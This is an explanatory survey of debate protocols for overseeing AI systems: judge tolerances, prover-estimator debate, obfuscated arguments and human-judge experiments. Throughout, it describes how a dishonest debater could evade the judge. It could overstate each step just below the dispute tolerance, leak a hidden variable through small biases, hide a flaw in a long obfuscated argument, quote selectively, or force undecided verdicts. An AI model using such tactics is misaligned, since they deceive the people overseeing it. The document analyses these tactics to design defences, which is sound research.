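Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. They treat the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify the gate, then three more for its claimed output and two inputs. The total is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. For any question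 that depends on the whole of a million-bit input, the researchers put the minimum at around 20 bits, but a large computation on that input can take more.

These theoretical results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes when checking. They leave open what happens when the judge has to consult human opinion. Finding the disputed step therefore takes little work, at least in theory. Most of the work is in settling that step when people disagree about the answer.

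### Disputing a probability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for disagreement by treating a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of a "yes". The proposer claims the whole procedure would end in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. The debate then goes through the procedure in order.

1. The proposer states the probability of a "yes" at the current step, given the answers so far.
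2. The debaters settle the answer by chance. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the answer is "yes". Neither debater can steer the outcome as long as the other's number is random.
3. The critic either lets the step pass or disputes the stated probability, which ends the debate.
4. After a dispute, the judge puts that one question to many people. If the share who answer "yes" differs from the stated probability by the tolerance or more, the proposer loses. Otherwise it wins.

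If the critic never objects, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer reviews the published studies and leaves one out, stating a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins only if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw.

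A critic can challenge an overstatement even if the underlying claim turns out to be true. Suppose the coding system claims that 90% of qualified reviewers would accept its 40 tests as covering the specification, when only 60% would. The critic can dispute the 90% without finding a bug, and the judge can measure the difference even if the module turns out to be flawless.

The rule penalizes understatement in the same way, so a proposer that says 40% in this case also loses. Accuracy is measured against what people would say. If 90% of reviewers would wrongly accept 40 tests as proof, then 90% is the correct number to state, and a critic that disputes it will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

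### What the constant K measures

A small error at one step may be harmless, but a procedure can magnify many small errors into a wrong conclusion. The Lipschitz constant *K* limits this magnification. If every probability of a human "yes" is off by at most some amount, the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes" changes by less than *K* times that amount.

In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) contrast two ways of summarising a population's answers to a yes-or-no question: the average and the parity, which is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Slight errors in each person's probability barely change the average but can completely change the parity. Suppose that none of 1,000 people would say "yes", but a model puts the probability at 0.1% for each. The expected share of "yes" answers is then off by only 0.1 percentage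 points, but the parity is wrong about 43% of the time. *K* is about 1 for a procedure that asks one random person and reports the answer, and about 1,000 for the parity.

An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a *K* of at most 10. *K* cannot be much smaller than 1 if the human judgements matter. If *K* were below 1/3, even reversing every judgement could not reduce a procedure's rate of "yes" answers from two-thirds to one-third. *K* = 1 is therefore a favourable case in which the judgements can still matter.

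### The tolerance when K = 1

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *d* as 150*K*, rounded up to a whole number, and set the judge's tolerance at 1/(4*d*). With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. In the caffeine example, the share of raters who see the flaw would have to lie between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

The critic relies on its own estimate of the probability, so it allows a margin for error and disputes a step only when that estimate differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(2*d*). The proof then separates errors by size.

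| Error in the stated probability | General formula | With *K* = 1 | What happens against an honest critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | below 3/(8*d*) | below 1/400 (0.25 points) | the critic normally lets it pass |
| Intermediate | from 3/(8*d*) to 3/(4*d*) | 0.25 to 0.5 points | the critic may or may not dispute it, and usually wins if it does |
| Large | 3/(4*d*) or more | at least 1/200 (0.5 points) | the proposer loses more than 96% of the time |

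The critic needs a margin because if it disputed every gap of 1/600, it would sometimes lose through sampling error. With high probability, the critic's estimate and the judge's are each within 1/1200 of the truth. If the critic measures a gap of 1/300, the true gap is therefore at least 1/400, and the judge will measure at least 1/600. A proposer whose own estimate is accurate to 1/1200 loses fewer than 2% of disputes. The chance of exposure is therefore far higher than the one in three needed for deterrence in the invented calculation above.

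To reach this precision, the judge draws 192*d*² ln 100 samples. With *d* = 150, that is

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

human judgements on one question. The number depends on the proof as well as the problem. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same accuracy with about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked their main theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-verified proofs, using somewhat different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those.

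The judge needs no more human judgements for a procedure of a million steps than for one of a thousand, but the number needed grows with the square of *K*. With *K* = 10, the tolerance shrinks to 1/6000 and the number of judgements rises to about two billion. The debaters have to make even more estimates because they estimate every step. In a procedure of 1,000 steps with *K* = 1, each debater makes about 50 million predictions per step, though these require no human time.

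No one will ask millions of people whether a test suite is adequate, so a real judge would have to accept a wider tolerance. When opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people and about 10 for a sample of 100. Overstatements smaller than these margins would be hard to tell from chance.

These rules change the outcome of the ten-step argument in which the proposer claims 99% for each step instead of 95%. The four-point gap is eight times the error that the critic is nearly certain to dispute, so the proposer loses at the first step. The judge never has to consider the ten steps together, because the tolerance is strict enough to stop errors from accumulating. Even a practical judge could catch this overstatement, since a few hundred raters are usually enough to distinguish 95% from 99%. But if the proposer claimed 96% for each step,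 the same raters would probably miss it, and the proposer's confidence in the conclusion would still rise from about 60% to 66%.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is about verdicts. If the procedure would output "yes" more than two-thirds of the time, an honest proposer wins at least 3/5 of debates, whatever its opponent does. If the procedure would output "yes" less than a third of the time, an honest critic limits the proposer to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap, and about 130 independent debates would raise 3/5 to 99%. The theorem does not cover procedures that fall between a third and two-thirds, including the ten-step argument, whose true probability is 60%. The claims about overstatement come from the proof's analysis of individual steps.

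Some of the five premises of deterrence hold here by assumption, since the critic can find any sizeable gap and the judge decides only by the check. That requires a good deal:

- The debaters can predict human judgements very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may credit them with too much ability.
- People could, with enough time, have checked the whole argument by reading it. Other arguments need other methods, such as prover-estimator debate.
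- *K* is small, and the designers know a safe upper limit for it when they set the tolerance.
- Each rater answers independently.
- Training actually produces the honest strategy. The theorem establishes that an efficient honest strategy exists and has the better chance of winning, which gives training something to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would also keep the critic after training. When someone uses the finished system, the proposer and critic still debate, but without human raters, and the user trusts the proposer's answer unless the critic objects. The system therefore does not rely on the proposer to avoid overstatement without a critic checking it. However, with no raters to settle disputes, a critic that objects too readily would block good answers.

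The proposer can overstate every step by an amount too small to dispute, but the rules leave it little room for escalation in the strict sense. It states one number for each step and never returns to it, so it cannot begin with "passed its tests" and end with "safe".

### Biases too small to dispute

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), of the Australian science agency CSIRO, ask whether a debater that stays within the tolerance and reaches the right verdict can also use the debate to convey something else. In their example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe, but it also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not what the debate is about. It can choose evidence that proves the bridge unsafe and also hints at poor maintenance, without making any false statement.

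They model this within doubly-efficient debate. A hidden variable *Q* is either +1 or −1, and the judge does not need to know which. At every step, the proposer honestly estimates the probability, then shifts it up by a small amount Δ if *Q* is +1 or down by Δ if *Q* is −1. The debaters use the shifted probabilities to determine the answers, so the recorded answers are weakly correlated with *Q*.

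If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the shift hardly affects who wins. Against an honest critic, the proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the procedure returns "yes". But Holland and colleagues prove that the record's information about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the record contains a substantial part of what there is to know. Similarly, a coin's slight bias is almost undetectable in one toss but becomes clear over many thousands.

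With *K* = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps. A debater restricted to such small shifts would need a very long debate to reveal much. The proof also assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%, so routine steps do not count towards the total.

Holland and colleagues measure the disclosure of a hidden variable, *Q*, rather than overstatement. A debater that raised every probability by the same amount, whatever the value of *Q*, would overstate every step while disclosing nothing about *Q*. But their result on verdicts may still apply to overstatement. If a consistent shift of up to 1/2400 leaves the proposer's chance of winning almost unchanged, a reward for winning will do little to remove a habit of overstating by that much. It will also do little to create one, so such a habit would need another cause.

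A habit of slightly overstating estimates would hardly affect the verdict, because the tolerance keeps the combined effect of small errors below one percentage point. But it could mislead someone who uses the record for another purpose. Suppose the procedure estimates the probability that each of 10,000 components would pass a review, and a manager later adds up these estimates to predict how many will fail. If each estimate is too high by 1/2400, the manager will predict about four too few failures. The critic would have had no reason to object, because each error was within the tolerance.

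### A check across rounds

In response, Holland and colleagues let the critic not only dispute the latest step but also claim that the proposer's estimates have drifted in one direction over the last *W* steps. The judge then samples human opinion on all *W* questions and adds up the errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. The proposer loses if the total is at least √*W*/(4*d*) in either direction.

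Random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, so their total grows only with the square root of *W*. A consistent bias adds the same amount at each step, so its total eventually exceeds theirs. Holland and colleagues prove that a proposer that shifts every estimate by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most 1/150 of debates against an honest critic, while an unbiased proposer arguing for a correct "yes" wins at least 3/5.

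The judge does the extra work, drawing 192*d*² ln(100*W*) samples for each of the *W* steps. The debaters' sampling stays the same. With *K* = 1, the formulas give these figures.

| Steps in the check | Bias it is sure to detect, with high probability | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original dispute) | 1/200 | 19.9 million |
| 16 | 1/600 | 510 million |
| 256 | 1/2400 | 11.2 billion |
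| 10,000 | 1/15,000 | 597 billion |

Detecting a bias of 1/2400 takes more than 560 times as many judgements as settling a single step. Halving the detectable bias requires four times as many steps and slightly more than four times as many judgements. Better constants would lower all these totals, but a fourfold increase is usual when doubling the precision of a statistical estimate.

The check also misses some consistent exaggeration. Suppose a coding system overstates the probability that reviewers would approve its tests and understates, by the same amount, the probability that they would find a security flaw. Both errors make the release look safer, but one is positive and the other negative, so they cancel in the judge's total. Designers could avoid this by wording every question so that "yes" favours the proposer. Even then, a debater could favour its conclusion at some steps and lean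 the other way at steps that matter less. Holland and colleagues claim to limit only the strategy they studied, in which the debater shifts every estimate in the same direction.

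## Claims whose support is too long to check

Doubly-efficient debate requires the proposer to write out its argument in full, but many arguments are too long for that. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that reasoning that is short for an AI system can become far too long to write out when every step must be simple enough for a person to judge. The debaters then have to dispute one branch at a time instead, as Alice and Bob did over the primes. Bob knew which branch to pick because he could count the primes himself, but a critic may know that a claim is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

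People learned to exploit this in the same physics debates that had revealed the problem of shifting definitions, as *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but not solve the puzzle themselves. Dishonest debaters also dodged questions or made true statements that were misleading when taken together, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each tactic. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

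A debater can construct a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. Suppose it has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and supports F with two subclaims: A is true, and if A is true then F is true. Since F is false, exactly one of the subclaims is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true. The debater defends each subclaim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. That gives four subclaims with one error among them, and after seven rounds there are 128, of which 127 are true.

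In the physics debates, the debaters chose subclaims that sounded like what an honest debater would say. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct a flawed argument of this kind for every question they studied, including puzzles about icebergs and a circular train track. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence comes from only one group's experience.

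### A hundred steps and one flaw

Suppose the coding system defends the claim "the module is correct" with a 100-step argument. Every step must hold, and one is wrong. Based on many examples of similar code, the critic predicts with high confidence that there is a bug. But it can't identify the wrong step or turn those examples into an argument the judge could check.

If the judge has time to check one step and the critic picks it at random, they find the flaw 1% of the time. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because the critic has to guess which half contains the flaw at every split, so the odds stay at about 1%. In the earlier invented calculation, deterrence required a chance of exposure above one in three, which would take 34 checks. With the same figures and a single check, the overstated claim has a 79.4% chance of winning, compared with 60% for a modest claim.

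If all 100 steps are right and a dishonest critic says there is a mistake somewhere, the judge hears much the same debate. A sound argument passes every check, but an argument with one wrong step still passes 99% of single checks. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound is therefore only 50.3% confident after one successful check. Ten successful checks of different steps raise this to 52.6%, and fifty raise it to 67%.

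The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano show partial arguments that had around 30 subclaims with less than half of the argument laid out. The debaters' largest disagreement over any final subclaim was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a subclaim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

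The judge could trust a long argument if there were good reason to think the critic would have found any mistake in it. In the earlier example, the proposer's confidence rose from 70% to 85% when a critic that would catch 60% of bugs found none. If the critic would catch only 1% of bugs, finding none would raise that confidence only to 70.2%.

Barnes and Christiano use the factoring of large numbers to show when a critic's failure to find a flaw is evidence that an argument is sound. A standard test can quickly show that the product of two very large primes is not itself prime, but there is no known efficient way to find the two factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these subclaims is false but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano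 don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that the proof behind the test is much easier to check than the search for factors. A failure to find a mistake in the proof would therefore be evidence that it is correct. An expert whose confidence comes from having solved hundreds of similar problems may have no such explanation.

A system that is merely unsure whether its module is correct can also build a long argument in which every step is probably right, and the critic cannot tell which step is wrong.

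Barnes and Christiano found a remedy for overconfidence about single subclaims. Suppose one debater gives a subclaim a 99.99% chance of being true and the other gives the correct figure, 98%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the truth, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. They instead score the debaters with a logarithmic rule. The overconfident debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the subclaim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false, so it loses about 0.09 on average. But the rule can penalize overconfidence only when the judge checks a false subclaim, which in the 100-step argument happens in one check out of a hundred.

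### Asking for the supporting sentences

A commenter on "Debate update" proposed a simpler rule. Each debater first writes a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, and reads the other's. During the debate, a debater can quote a passage from the opponent's argument and call it unsupported, and the opponent must reply with the sentences that support it. The commenter expected that an honest debater could find a contradiction or an unsupported statement in a dishonest text.

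The authors replied that this works, but only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to write down in full. In complexity theory terms, the method can then settle questions in MA instead of PSPACE. MA contains the problems for which a fast checker, which may use random numbers, can verify a proof of manageable length. They still thought it a good suggestion, close to how they imagined running debates in practice. "Debate update" also points out that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read them.

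The proposed rule would expose many ordinary overstatements. If the critic quotes "the module is correct" and asks what supports it, the coding system can only point to the sentence reporting 40 passed tests. The rule would also make escalation easier to spot, because a stronger claim that first appears in the closing statement would have no support in a text written before the debate.

The rule that debaters must support every claim in writing would also deal with the 100-step argument, because a hundred steps are few enough to write out, provided that the critic could recognise the faulty step on reading it. The rule fails when the full argument would be too long to write out. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more situations than those in which they could write out an argument for a layperson to check. In the remaining situations, the rule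 would force an expert debater to claim less than its evidence supports.

### Making the prover challenge the doubts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability, and the prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer who may be unable to find a bug but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

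The debate has *d* rounds of breaking down claims, followed by a final check.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
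4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it until they have completed *d* rounds.
5. The prover says whether the estimate for the last subclaim is too low or too high, and the judge decides whether that subclaim is true.

In the payoffs below, *a* is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The designers choose a number ρ, which sets how fragile an argument they will accept, and *r* is 1/ρ. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

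| Stage | Prover's payoff |
|---|---|
| Opening | *r*^(*d*+1) if a random draw from the estimator's probability matches the prover's answer, otherwise 0 |
| Round *k*, from *d* down to 1 | *r*^*k* × *a* × (an outcome drawn from the new estimates − the old estimate) |
| Last subclaim | *a* × (the judge's answer − the estimate) |

An estimator that starts with a false probability must eventually either give accurate probabilities, which contradict its earlier ones, or have the judge check a false one. Because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each stage, an honest prover can then recover more than it has lost.

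Consider the flawed 100-step argument again, with a single round for simplicity. The estimator is sure that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0%. It gives each step 99%, adding that exactly one of them is wrong. Because these figures are consistent, the prover earns nothing until the last stage, when it can bet that the estimate for some step is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is sound and loses 0.99 if it has picked the flawed one. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so its average gain is

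0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding an error that it cannot locate itself.

The same payoffs discourage claims that go beyond what was tested. If the coding system has tested only domestic orders, it can show that the estimator's probability for those is too low, but it can't do the same for foreign orders unless it knows more about them than the estimator does. The opening payoff is proportional to the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer, so the estimator's remaining doubts reduce that payoff.

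### What the theorem guarantees and what it leaves out

The theorem has two parts. The first concerns an honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has an argument that is not too fragile. Whatever the estimator does, the prover's average payoff is at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1).

The second part covers every prover, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator that holds its average payoff across questions to at most

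P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that the designers can make small by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn at most 80% of the honest amount, plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg equilibrium.

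The guarantee covers whether the prover's answers are right, not whether the prover had support for them. The prover also can't make a weaker claim, because its opening answer can only be yes or no. The estimator's probability indicates how much confidence the argument deserves, so a user who wants a measured claim would have to read it as well as the prover's answer.

The condition on the honest argument is called ρ-stability. Let *z* be the true answers to the subclaims and *f* the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every set of random answers *z*′ in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

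P(*f*(*z*′) ≠ *f*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

Small errors in the subclaims must have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised this condition in 2026 after finding a mistake in the version their original proof relied on.

Suppose the claim is that most published studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing that majority would mean overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If the errors are spread evenly over the favourable studies, that is an error of 25% in each, so ρ is 4. In an argument of 100 steps that must all hold, an error of 1% in each step can make the conclusion false every time, so ρ is 100.

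If the designers set ρ to 4 and allow one round, the prover's payoff is 1/16 when both the prover and the estimator are honest. An estimator might instead assign a true conclusion a probability of 0% and spread its doubts evenly over the subclaims.

| True claim | Prover's payoff if the estimator is honest | Payoff if it falsely says 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the studies favour the drug | 0.0625 | at least 0.25 |
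| All 100 steps are sound | 0.0625 | 0.01 |

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so its best strategy is to be honest about the studies and deny the 100-step argument, even though every step is right. The prover then gains an average of 0.01 from the sound argument, hardly more than the zero it gains from the argument with a hidden flaw.

Splitting the 100 steps in two at each round lowers ρ to 2 per split, but the debate then needs seven rounds. Since 2^7 is 128, getting a useful training signal again takes roughly as many debates as there are steps. This is feasible for an argument with a hundred steps but not for one with trillions.

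Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones, but prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments whether or not they are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safe choice, since the estimator's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds even without stability. They also think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on the precise values of many uncertain human judgements. Rejecting fragile arguments gives a prover a reason to look for several independent pieces of evidence instead of a long chain of reasoning, but some true claims may have no such support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof language such as Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the empirical ones.

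### Objecting that a claim is too fragile

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) handle the same arguments with a simpler protocol. The first debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second either wins at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, or chooses a subclaim to dispute further.

Li and colleagues give the example of a researcher who says that a majority of 99 papers supports a statistical assumption. If the researcher lists two-thirds of the papers as support and the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers must be wrong or misdescribed. An opponent that checks one at random has a 25% chance of finding a bad one, and ten independent attempts raise the chance to 94%. If the researcher lists only 50 of the 99, a single bad paper would reverse the majority, and the opponent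 might have to check all 50 to find it. The opponent can instead object that the majority depends on every listed paper being right, without finding a bad one.

This lets the critic answer the coding system's 100-step argument by saying that every step has to be right, which the judge can confirm from how the steps combine. A proposer that presents a fragile case as secure therefore loses. So does a proposer whose fragile case happens to be sound, as in prover-estimator debate.

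The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate by guaranteeing results for each question, not just on average over many, and by making honest play each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. However, flaws are harder to find when a claim rests on more levels of subclaims. If the claim about papers rests on three levels of such majorities, each random search has only a 1/4³, or 1/64, chance of reaching a flaw, so finding one with 95% probability takes about 190 searches. An exhaustive check, with 99 subclaims under each claim, would mean examining about 970,000 at the lowest level.

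Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can query judgements but has no information about how they relate to one another. For an argument with *d* levels, finding a flaw with reasonable probability takes on the order of ρ^*d* queries. Every black-box protocol is therefore limited in which fragile arguments it can accept, and accepting more would require some knowledge of how human judgements are structured.

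### The first attempt to train it

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by constructing one with a method that repeatedly consults the true answers. Nobody can run that method on questions whose answers are unknown, so a real system would have to learn to estimate well through training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried this with small language models and found that neither debater learned its role.

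Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried versions with three and eight billion. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the judge's place and used a majority vote over several checks to decide whether the final subclaims were true.

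Training ran for up to 100 rounds with the smallest model. In every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). Every fifth round, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for breaking down claims in ways that led to correct answers.

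The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger models did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter version trained for four days. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

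Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation: the game may reward honest play at equilibrium, but training gives the models no usable signal for getting there. In their abstract, they go further and say that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. The results fit uninformative behaviour better, because a prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have changed its behaviour and earned more as training went on.

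The experiment is therefore better evidence about the implementation than about the theory. The theorem requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims and an estimator that responds well to the prover, and these models could do neither. Under the theoretical payoffs, a prover that knew whether the last subclaim was true could earn 0.5 from an estimator that always gave an estimate of 50%. The smallest prover also received only about 20 updates, which may be too few to change its behaviour much. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory, and they list small models, shallow debates and poor subclaims among their limitations. They nevertheless describe the failures as structural rather than a result of scale, which is hard to establish with models of at most eight billion parameters.

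They also did not test obfuscated arguments. Their debates were too shallow to hide a flaw deep in a long argument, and they did not measure how often provers hid flaws or overstated their evidence, so the experiment does not show whether prover-estimator debate would deter either. It does show that models can fail to learn anything from a reward with the right equilibrium, which is a gap in the argument for deterrence. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator on clean subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, then training the prover against it, and then testing both on arguments with hidden flaws.

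### Letting the judge return no verdict

A judge facing a long argument that neither side can settle could also decline to choose a winner. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research plan by Anthropic and New York University in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. These undecided endings, called "graceful failures", are meant to protect against obfuscated arguments. The experiments in the update do not test this idea, because the judge had to choose between two answers.

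When the judge can't tell whether an argument is sound, an undecided verdict would be accurate and would stop an obfuscated argument from winning. But if debaters are rewarded more for a draw than for a loss, a debater that is likely to lose could try to force a draw by making the debate too complicated to judge.

Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, that a modest claim wins 60% of the time, and that either debater can force an undecided verdict. The proposer can do this with an obfuscated argument, and the critic by insisting on an error it cannot locate. To discourage both, an undecided verdict has to be worth less than 0.6 to the proposer and less than 0.4 to the critic. This is impossible in a zero-sum game, because the two payoffs must add up to 1. The same problem arises whatever the proposer's chance of winning, so one of the debaters can always do at least as well by forcing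 an undecided verdict.

The designers could drop the zero-sum rule and give both debaters a low payoff for an undecided verdict. A payoff of 0.3 each would be low enough in this example. But a debater with only a 20% chance of winning would still prefer an undecided verdict, so the payoff might have to be close to zero. A proposer would then have good reason to avoid claims that the judge cannot settle, including true ones.

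Prover-estimator debate instead resolves the problem by putting the burden of proof on the prover. If nobody can show where the estimator's doubts are wrong, the prover gets little reward, and the estimator has no need to force a draw. With an undecided verdict, the user would at least know that the question is still open, whereas a judge forced to choose would present one answer as the winner. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to verify. If they are right, a careful judge would have to leave many debates about those decisions undecided.

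## Evidence the judge can check for itself

Fewer debates would have to end undecided if debaters had to produce evidence the judge could inspect. In most debate experiments, the evidence is a quotation. The debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, and a program compares every passage they quote with that text. A passage that matches exactly is called a verified quote, and the judge can rely on its wording without trusting the debater who chose it.

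If debaters could only make assertions about a story, one might claim that a character died and the other that he survived, and the judge couldn't tell which was right. With verified quotes, the debater who is right can often quote the passage that shows it. A dishonest debater can no longer pass off invented quotes, so it has to build its case from sentences that are in the text.

### What a verified quote proves

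A match proves only that the quoted words are in the source. The quote may still be irrelevant to the disputed claim, misrepresent the rest of the source, or not be enough to establish the conclusion.

Suppose the coding system's test log contains the line "40 passed" and, below it, "12 skipped: foreign orders". The system quotes only the first line and claims that the module is correct. The program confirms the quote, but the critic can quote the second line to show the judge that the system left out something important. Now suppose that nobody wrote tests for foreign orders. The critic then has no line to quote and must argue that 40 passes are too few to support the claim. A text rarely includes a list of what it fails to establish, so verified quotes help an opponent more against selective quotation than against an overstated conclusion.

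*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) contains a real example. The question is what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot in a science fiction story. The right answer is that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. One writer had to defend a wrong answer, that Pond showed his humility by how he behaved at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer quoted a line saying that Pond "would have preferred something a bit more tangible in the way of reward", and another saying he would rather retire on a small income than make two or three more trips to earn a larger one. The writer concluded from these lines that Pond wanted only enough money for life's necessities.

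Both quotes are genuine, but they don't support that conclusion. Pond may have had enough of space travel, and wishing for a more tangible reward than a watch is not obviously humble. Neither passage describes how he behaved at the banquet. An opponent could have pointed this out, but in this experiment the two sides wrote their arguments independently.

### When arguments added nothing to the excerpts

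Parrish and colleagues took their questions from a draft of QuALITY, the collection of long passages that Guan and Hou later used to train a prover and an estimator. They hired 14 experienced writers and assigned each a roughly equal number of right and wrong answers to defend. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, with one to three supporting excerpts from the passage. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they defended.

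The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All of them could look at the whole story. Some also saw the excerpts, and others saw both the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story. The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

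The excerpts helped even though they were picked by advocates, half of whom were defending a wrong answer. In a later survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the excerpts had been significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

The failure may have occurred because nobody had to answer an opponent. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still performed about equally well with and without the arguments, so one round of rebuttal was not enough to make the arguments useful in this setting.

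### How consultants hid evidence

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but hid the story from the judge, except for what the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, all from New York University and 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The average story had 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of it in a round. The researchers analysed only questions that took more than a sentence or two of context to answer, because a single quote might settle the others.

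The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge lost 0.05 points for each extra round, so it was worth continuing only if the judge expected to learn something. The researchers used the same procedure whether the debaters were human experts or GPT-4, and the judges were always human.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quoted characters per round | Average rounds |
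|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 362 | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 127 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 | 4.2 |

With human experts, debate had a ten-point advantage over consultancy, which would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of debaters changed in between.

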